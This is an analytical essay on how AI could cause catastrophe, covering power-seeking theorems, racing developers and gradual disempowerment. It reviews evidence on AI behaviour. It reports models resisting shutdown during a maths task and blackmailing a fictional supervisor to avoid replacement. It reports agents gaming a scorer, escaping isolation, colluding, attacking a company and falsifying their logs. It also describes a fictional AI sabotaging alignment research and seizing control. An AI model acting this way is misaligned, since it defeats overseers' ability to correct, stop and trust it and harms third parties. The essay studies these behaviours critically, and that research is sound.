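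### Power as a means to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) tried to explain why an AI system with a harmless goal might still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves and their goals from interference. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

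The mechanism needs a goal, a way to predict the results of different actions, and a process that picks the action that best serves the goal. Nobody has to build in a desire to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them.

We need a way of counting goals before we can say that most of them favour survival. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provided one using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

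Suppose a robot can press a button that switches it off for good, or walk into a hall and then settle permanently in one of $k$ rooms. It cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its goals, so we draw a reward for each of the $k+1$ final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

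With three rooms the probability is 75 per cent, and with 99 rooms it is 99 per cent.

The result doesn't depend on independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 100, can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the off state in six of them and to a room in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues claim that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states.

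"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour keeping more options open. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost reaches only the "game over" state, whereas one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive if the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

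Turner and colleagues also defined a measure of power:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward $R$ that the agent can collect from state $s$, $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 0.5 and the hall with three rooms has 0.75. (It is an accident of the even spread that this matches the probability above.)

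The two measures can conflict. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is not optimal for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions can raise it a great deal.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement. They extended the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. These more general results still don't explain how a system gets its goals.

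### From possible goals to trained systems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve their goals. The second is that agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that agents will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

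How much power an agent would pursue depends on the risk and on what it already has. Suppose an agent gets 60 per cent of what it wants by obeying people, 90 per cent if it escapes their control, and nothing if it tries to escape and fails. Trying gives it more on average if the chance of failure is below a third. If obeying gives it 89 per cent instead, trying is better only if that chance is below about 1 per cent. The theorems don't specify the chance of failure or how much the agent gets from each outcome.

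Thorstad also argues that a theorem about shutdown supports the wrong step of the argument. The theorem could help to explain why we couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower us, but not why the system would try. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone.

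Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the robot's off state with a closed-off network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the robot can only count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states where the robot could settle and the three rooms remain, the earlier reasoning gives a 75 per cent chance that the robot prefers Dreamland. If we accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. If we reply that a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, we admit that counting states was a poor guide to what agents will do.

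I think this is a good objection to the count, but one version of the argument avoids it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares sets of options by whether one contains the other. A robot that stays on can usually bring about what would have happened if it were off, by doing nothing. Its options when on therefore include its only option when off, however finely we divide up the states. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the larger set in such a case. The rooms and Dreamland don't contain each other, so this comparison doesn't rank them.

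Most real choices open some options and close others, so Tarsney concludes that convergence on power may often be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. He thinks it is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could also bring about whatever its other options offered.

How likely an AI system is to seek power depends on how it gets its goals. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the road and robbing her. If he swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But he isn't lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random. Training doesn't give an AI system goals at random either. Turner and colleagues accept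 that some rearrangements may be likelier than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. Their count of rearrangements is therefore not a probability of power-seeking, just as Tadepalli's 49 per cent was not a probability of takeoff.

Tarsney replies that a tendency shared by most goals still matters if, before releasing a system, developers can't be confident that training has removed it. He leaves open how hard that will be. Thorstad is optimistic, partly because language models understand human morality well, though a system could understand what we want without being motivated to do it.

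Gallow's objection in *Instrumental Divergence* applies even if goals are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with the figure of 75 per cent. The robot is as likely to prefer the button to the kitchen as the kitchen to the button, but pressing the button is the best plan only if the robot prefers it to the kitchen, the library and the cellar, which happens a quarter of the time.

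Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the button has one certain result, while each room is a gamble among ten equally likely results. The average of ten results is rarely extreme, so a room is less likely to be the best option. If the rewards are independent and normally distributed, the button is best about 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. The robot is still more likely to stay on, but that could change if it also had several predictable ways to keep out of trouble. In an online discussion of a decision where these two biases conflict, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger.

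He finds two further biases, one towards preserving one's desires and one towards having more choices later, but no bias towards survival or resources as such. He concludes that his findings give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

The theorems explain how a system could seek power without anything like human ambition. This is a good answer to some AI researchers who have dismissed the worry as a projection of human instincts onto machines. But it is a how-possibly explanation, and before expecting a particular system to seek power, we would need to know what goals its training had given it.

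### Racing to be first

A developer might release a dangerous AI system even if it badly wanted to avoid a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer an explanation in which several teams compete to build the first AI. They assume that this AI will be very powerful and transform the world, so each team wants to finish first, even if it has to skimp on safety. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

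A simpler game with made-up numbers shows how this works. Each team values winning safely at 1, a safe win by a rival at 0.7, and a disaster at 0. Careful teams never cause a disaster. A careless team always beats careful ones, but if it wins there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that take equal care are equally likely to win. The expected values to a team are:

| | Two teams | Four teams |
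|---|---|---|
| Every team is careful | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| This team alone is careless | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Every team is careless | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With two teams, neither gains by being careless as long as the other is careful. With four careful teams, each has only a one-in-four chance of winning, so any one of them would do better by being careless. If all four reason this way, each gets 0.62 instead of the 0.775 it would get if all were careful. More hostility has a similar effect. If the two teams valued each other's success at 0.5 instead of 0.7, being careful together would be worth only 0.75 to each, and either would do better by being careless.

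Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. (In the example, skill doesn't matter at all.) To their surprise, they find that the danger grows when teams know more about one another. This could happen when two teams learn they are exactly level, because a tiny cut in precautions would then win the race, giving each a reason to take fewer precautions than the other. If they didn't know who was ahead, the same cut would improve their chances only slightly. But a team that discovered it was far ahead could take more care and still win, so the overall effect depends on how close races usually are.

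This result is a problem for people who, like Cunningham and colleagues, want AI companies to publish more about their progress. The figures that would help outsiders test a takeoff model might also show rivals that they are level. Information about precautions could have the opposite effect. In the game with two teams, it is also an equilibrium for both to be careless, because a team that took care alone would certainly lose. Each team would choose to be careful if it were sure that the other was careful too, so reliable inspections might be enough. With four teams, someone would also have to be able to punish carelessness.

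The version with four teams is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two suspected bank robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Economists, political scientists and biologists have used this structure to explain many kinds of competition and cooperation. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) report in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that the journal archive JSTOR lists almost 16,000 articles about it since 1960.

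Northcott and Alexandrova argue that, despite all this work, the prisoner's dilemma has largely failed to explain anything of interest to social scientists or biologists. Their main case is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous account of why opposing soldiers in the trenches of the First World War often avoided shooting each other. They argue that people have greatly overstated its success, and that the dilemma's record is probably just as poor elsewhere.

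Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a race explains what AI companies do. To show that it does, someone would have to establish how the companies rank the possible outcomes and whether skipping precautions makes them faster. In the example, changing one value from 0.7 to 0.5 made two careful teams careless. A company might also neglect safety because its managers think the danger is small, in which case it would do so even without rivals.

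A defender of the race model can answer much as Schelling's defenders do. Just as Schelling showed that sharp segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, the race model shows that a dangerous release doesn't require a reckless developer, and it can do so without fitting any real company. But it doesn't explain how an AI system built with too little care would escape human control, since the model includes only a probability of disaster.

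### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control even if no AI system disobeys an order. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over society to the point of existential catastrophe, without any single transformative advance or openly hostile AI. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they expect AI to replace workers and then economic decision-makers, AI-made content to change how culture develops, and states to come to rely on AI administrations that are effective but leave citizens little say.

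These changes could reinforce one another. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, that reason weakens, and people have less to bargain with when they object to further changes. No one has to intend this outcome, since each manager or minister may only be choosing the cheaper or better service.

The economic part is the easiest to draw as a mechanism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flow chart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The last step holds only if people have no other income, and a government could provide it. Losing a job is also different from losing control, since retired people don't have jobs but still vote in large numbers.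 The mechanism explains loss of control only if political influence depends on economic usefulness, which is the hardest part to measure.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related path in which smaller harms add up until they pass critical thresholds. She calls such risks accumulative and contrasts them with decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe. Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together these harms weaken society's ability to recover, and eventually some event sets off a collapse.

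To see what her account adds, suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 10, and its resilience falls by 1 each year. A shock of size 7 does no lasting damage in the first year but causes a collapse in the fifth, when the society can withstand only a size of 6. The shock explains why the society collapsed that year and not the next, while the accumulated harm explains why it collapsed under a shock no larger than one it had survived four years earlier. An investigator who looked only for a decisive event would find the shock but miss the accumulated harm that made it decisive.

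Jedlička's main objection is that both accounts include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks real people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies, so society could take a different path or reverse course.

A made-up equation shows how much depends on this. Let $x$ be the share of important decisions that AI systems make, and suppose it changes each year at the rate

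$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.4\,x(1-x) - \text{resistance}$$

The first term makes AI spread faster as more organisations feel pressure to copy those that already use it, until few are left to convert. The outcome depends on the form of the resistance:

| Resistance | What happens to AI's share of decisions |
|---|---|
| None | It rises towards 100 per cent |
| $0.2x$ | It settles at 50 per cent |
| $0.6x(1-x)^2$ | It falls towards zero from below one third, and rises towards 100 per cent from above |

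In the last case, people resist more as AI spreads but become less able to resist as they lose influence. At first their resistance is strong enough to limit AI's share. If that share passes one third, perhaps because a war or recession pushes governments to automate quickly, resistance becomes too weak to bring it back down.

This supports Jedlička's complaint that leaving out resistance is a serious omission. It also suggests how defenders of gradual disempowerment could answer him. They could accept that people will resist but argue that resistance depends on the influence people are losing, since a strike is a weak threat once employers no longer need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment could follow from current trends and incentives, but they don't treat it as inevitable, and they call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence.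 We can therefore read much of their account as a projection of what would happen if people did too little to prevent it.

Resistance does not guarantee a good outcome either. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from conflicts that begin because people expect very powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists. He names many social processes that could redirect events, such as mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, but does not say how strong each would be. The direction of events in the table depends on their strength.

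### Could the mechanisms act together?

All three mechanisms are still sketches. The power-seeking theorems describe precisely how an agent with given goals would choose, but leave out how training produces those goals and how the agent would overcome human opposition. The race model explains why developers would take too little care, but leaves out almost everything about the AI system itself. Gradual disempowerment includes the widest range of factors, from wages to elections, but we know least about how strongly they affect one another. The theorems alone are not a good reason to trust the power-seeking account most, because they cover the part of the mechanism that was already fairly clear.

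Each mechanism could explain something that another leaves unexplained. Thorstad asks why anyone would deploy a badly misaligned system, and a race is one possible reason. A power-seeking system might have no means of taking power unless companies and governments had already given it control of their bank accounts and infrastructure.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that some system tries to seize control and a 5 per cent chance that such an attempt succeeds, which gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a race doubles the chance of an attempt, the risk becomes 2 in 1,000. If wide dependence on AI quadruples the chance of success, the risk becomes 4 in 1,000. If both happen, the risk becomes 8 in 1,000. Someone who studied each mechanism separately and added up the increases would expect only 5 in 1,000.

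The mechanisms could also interfere with each other. If an AI system tried to seize power and failed, people might be frightened into resisting in the way Jedlička describes, and stop a gradual displacement they would otherwise have accepted. Displacement could make seizing power unnecessary if AI systems already had all the influence they needed to achieve their goals.

The mechanisms also need different remedies. An agreement among developers might end a race without changing any system's goals. An AI system that never resisted shutdown would not pose the danger Omohundro described, but people could still gradually lose control of it. They might still have an off switch but be unable to use it because the hospitals or the power grid could no longer run without the system.

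## Do the observed actions of AI systems support the proposed mechanisms?

In tests since 2025, AI systems have disabled scripts that would have shut them down and have blackmailed a fictional supervisor. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company. These actions resemble Omohundro's prediction that systems with harmless goals would protect themselves and acquire resources. But an action supports a mechanism only if it would have been less likely without that mechanism, so we learn little from these actions if a merely confused system would have acted the same way. We can learn less from them about racing or gradual disempowerment, which mostly concern what people and institutions do.

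### Hoops and smoking guns

Researchers who study single cases, such as a war or a coup, distinguish several tests of a causal claim. Failing a hoop test rules a hypothesis out, but passing proves little. A man suspected of burgling a house in Leeds can only be guilty if he was in Leeds that night, but so were several hundred thousand other people. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing does little to weaken it. Finding the stolen watch in the man's pocket would nearly prove his guilt, but failing to find it would hardly clear him, because he could have sold it.

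We can put numbers on this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence $E$ if the hypothesis $H$ is true, divided by its probability if $H$ is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. If the man is guilty, he was certainly in Leeds, and if he isn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that he was there. Learning that he was there doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent, whereas learning that he was in Paris would reduce them to zero. Now suppose the police would find the watch on him 30 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 0.3 per cent of the time if he isn't. Finding it multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability of guilt to about 96 per cent. Not finding it only lowers the probability from 18 to 13 per cent.

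Most disputes about the behaviour of AI systems are about how likely the same behaviour would be without the proposed mechanism.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether AI models would let people shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the fullest version of the study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

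At least three explanations predict this result. The models might have a survival drive, meaning they value their own continuation for its own sake. They might resist because shutdown would stop them finishing the task. Or they might be confused about what the user wants, since the user has asked for answers and the shutdown prevents them from giving any. The basic experiment is a hoop test that all three explanations pass, so it can't distinguish between them.

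Schlatter and colleagues then varied the instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. That rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers added that this instruction took priority over all others.

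Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, suspected that the models were confused. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A run failed if the model first tried to save its answers, even if it never touched the script.

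| What the researchers changed | Runs in which Gemini complied | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shutdown interrupts the task) | 7% | No explanation over the others |
| They warned the model in advance to allow shutdown | 84% | Task completion or confusion over a strong survival drive |
| They said that shutdown took precedence, and how to comply | 100% | Confusion, or a push to finish tasks that yields to clear instructions |
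| They also said that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% | Almost anything over a strong survival drive |
| They moved the shutdown to after the task | 100% | Task completion or confusion over a survival drive |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The result with the threat of replacement is the strongest evidence against a survival drive. If such a drive made Gemini resist just 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. The data would still be consistent with a weak drive that always gives way to clear instructions, or with a stronger one if the model didn't believe the threat. In a third of the runs of the basic version where Gemini didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. One of the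 researchers compared its position to that of an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early, and who might well assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

The clarified instructions also explained both what took priority and how to comply, so we can't tell from these runs how much each change contributed.

### What the two groups still disagree about

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not always end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which should outrank the user's. If models resisted only because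 they were unsure which instruction ranked higher, they should have complied more often after the move, so this result counts against the simplest version of the confusion explanation.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never proposed a survival drive. They also think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. In its fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore difficult to interrupt.

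The remaining disagreement is about how much we should worry when a model resists shutdown to finish a task. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the same reasoning would lead a more capable system to seek power. Developers can forbid bad actions as they discover them, but they can't list them all in advance. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal taken from a prompt is very different from a goal a model carries from one situation to the next. If developers can write "obeying people comes first" into a prompt and the model reliably complies, they have a good way to limit the damage.

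The commenter seems right about the mechanism. Omohundro argues that a system resists being switched off because it couldn't then achieve its goal, and a model that resists in order to finish a maths task is doing the same thing on a small scale. The DeepMind experiments were mostly evidence against a survival drive, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. They also showed that clear instructions can outweigh the reason to resist, which greatly affects how dangerous the mechanism is.

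To separate task completion from confusion as explanations for resistance, we would need a model that resists shutdown even when it correctly identifies that the user prefers shutdown to the answers. Grok 4 comes closest, with a resistance rate of 67 per cent. Thorstad points out that this is one model out of thirteen, in one study of one task, and that most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. One widely used model could still do a lot of harm, but he is right that Grok 4 is a poor basis for a claim about AI systems in general. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a test of a different task, in which an AI model controlled a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

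### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models in invented office scenarios. In the best-known one, the model reads company emails and can work out that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

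Lynch and colleagues also tried removing the conflict between the model and the company by giving the models no explicit goal and describing the replacement system as having the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, so finishing an assigned task can't be the whole explanation. In the maths test, by contrast, resistance disappeared along with the conflict. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, or doubted that the replacement was equivalent. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

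But blackmail might be likely in this scenario even without self-preservation. Models learn from human stories, in which characters who face a deadline and discover a secret often use it for blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, notes that the scenarios made the harmful action the only way to preserve the model's goal. The models may therefore have been solving the problem they were given. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation from this study and one other as positive but weak, and considers role-playing and instruction-following still viable explanations.

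A better test would keep the story the same and change only whether the model would be replaced. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes such a test by Matteo Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model evaluates a proposed software upgrade. In one version the model is the system in use, and in the other it is the candidate to replace that system. If it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, unclear instructions are a poor explanation, because they would affect both versions. Role-play could still explain the difference, since a character in a story might also try to keep its job.

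### The lesson from ape language

The most general criticism of this research comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" after seeing a swan, and many researchers took such episodes as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

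Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) also relies too much on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. For example, in the famous anecdote about GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him to get past a test designed to keep out bots, a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated the browser for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also propose a simple control for the shutdown studies. We would not call a model dangerous for wavering between two dessert recommendations when its instructions conflict, so researchers should check whether wavering about shutdown is any different.

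The criticism about relying on anecdote applies more to the GPT-4 story than to the shutdown experiments, which report rates for many models and instructions. DeepMind also ran a version in which the shutdown came after the task, which is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues want. Their criticism of contrived scenarios applies more strongly to the blackmail study. They note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

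Palisade concedes that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. An existence proof is enough to support a how-possibly explanation, but not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur. Its value also depends on how many set-ups the researchers tried before finding it. If one set-up in a hundred produced something alarming by chance, a team that tried 200 would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one such result. According to one of Palisade's researchers, the shutdown result appeared on roughly the second attempt, which makes it more informative than a result from a long search.

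Some newer work is more systematic. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies features of a scenario separately, and distinguishes the conditions in which agents scheme on their own from the factors that help them succeed once they have guidance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had written a story to tempt them.

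Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of accidental faults in the tests, and they began looking for other ways to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, so they set out to deceive it. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

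The agents' pursuit of a test score therefore explains their actions better than a wish for power for its own sake. But the incident also fits Omohundro's mechanism, because the agents sought access, information, allies and concealment as means to that score, though nobody had told them to. They joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their task. An online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious, so the mechanism did not operate in every case.

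Conclusive evidence of a broader aim would be agents keeping access that no longer helped their score, or arranging to keep running after the test. METR's account of their motive gives no reason to expect either behavior. But it doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. Some of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose, but they had nothing to gain either. They may have been following orders, since one agent had sent out hundreds of assignments.

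METR had to infer motives partly from the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. But the conclusion about motive also rests on what the agents did. For most of the two days before the attack, more than half of their shared activity went into projects for deceiving the scorer.

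In both the OpenAI incident and the blackmail study, the system had no legitimate way to reach its goal. The researchers chose this for the blackmail study, which makes its result a poor guide to ordinary use. At OpenAI it happened by accident, and people will often make the same mistake when they give tasks to agents.

### From a test score to lasting loss of control

For people to lose control permanently, AI systems would need aims that outlast a single task, the resources to keep running, and the ability to withstand determined efforts to stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated well, but their activity wound down after many of their runs ended.

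Strong evidence for one step in this sequence has a limited effect on the estimated overall risk. Suppose we gave a 50 per cent chance that future AI systems will seek forbidden means when they can't reach a goal legitimately, and a 2 per cent chance that this would lead to permanent loss of control. The overall risk would be 1 per cent. If the incident raised the 50 per cent to 95, the overall risk would rise only to 1.9 per cent. It would rise further if the incident also made the later steps seem more likely. For example, someone who had assumed that AI agents would be bad at working together should now increase the 2 per cent as well.

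Thorstad objects that Schlatter and colleagues did not study a task in which resisting shutdown would cause significant harm. A system that cares even slightly about human welfare might resist shutdown during a maths test but comply if resisting would endanger lives. The attack on Hugging Face partly addresses this objection because it affected a real company, but it was far from a catastrophe. Researchers cannot safely run the decisive experiment, in which resistance would cause a catastrophe, so they can only raise the stakes gradually and see whether resistance falls.

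Researchers can also study where the behaviour comes from. The commenter on the DeepMind post predicted in 2025 that models would act on this kind of reasoning more as companies trained them on longer tasks. One of the investigators of the incident a year later calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident fits the commenter's prediction, and OpenAI itself describes one of the models involved as highly persistent. But several models were involved, and the investigation did not compare any of them with a version that had less of this training.

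The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants these investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. A developer could test a suspected cause by training a second model without those runs and giving it the same impossible tasks. If the second model reported that the tasks were impossible instead of trying to cheat, we would learn something about how training produces such behaviour, a question the power-seeking theorems do not address.

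## How can a scenario be judged before anyone knows whether it comes true?

We can ask in advance whether a scenario is possible, plausible and probable. A laboratory can train two AI systems differently and see which one cheats, but nobody can run such a test on a whole scenario in which a system deceives its makers, a committee votes to keep using it, and people lose control of the world.

### Possible, plausible and probable

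A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. According to *Modeling the Possible*, by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, the philosopher John Norton similarly thinks we should call an event that may never occur possible only if the evidence allows it. A scenario is plausible if we also know of causes that could produce each step, and if the people in it act roughly as we would expect. It is probable if it is more likely to happen than not.

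Detailed scenarios are almost never probable. Suppose a football fan predicts the score of each of next weekend's ten matches, and each prediction has a 10 per cent chance of being right. The list is plausible, but the chance that all ten scores are right is one in ten billion. We can hardly criticise the fan for this, since every other list is improbable too and one of them has to come true. It makes more sense to ask about the outline, such as whether the home teams will mostly win.

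### The AI 2027 story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In early 2026 a system called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. China steals the company's leading model in early 2027, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

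OpenBrain tries to train Agent-4 to be honest, but outside a narrow range of cases the training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding at tasks and continuing to advance AI, and it treats its official rules as an annoyance. It secretly sabotages some of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. An older system notices that adding noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some of this research, as though it had been using its intelligence to do badly. Someone leaks the safety team's memo. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while China's best company is only two months behind.

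In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, governments and companies defer to the AI, and robots build an economy that can run without people. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and, with only a few months' lead, builds a system that does what its developers intended.

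The AI 2027 team's median dates were later than 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* puts the median version of the story at around 2030 or 2031.

In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland explained that one reason for the difference is that a story made up of the most likely events leaves out surprises. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next month will never include it, but it has a 67 per cent chance of happening at least once in three years. Many surprises, such as a war or a shortage of chips, would delay AI, so a story without them will tend to place events too early.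 Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics could have objected that each one was unlikely.

### Five criteria

We can judge a scenario by whether it is consistent, what causes each step, where it branches, how the people in it respond, and what early signs it gives us to look for. Consistency is the easiest to check. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and ruling out one pair of conflicting answers removes 128 of them. CFG discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

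These are different reasons for discarding a scenario. CFG excluded scenarios in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not then become a high enough security priority. That political judgement is debatable, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon without automating rocket research.

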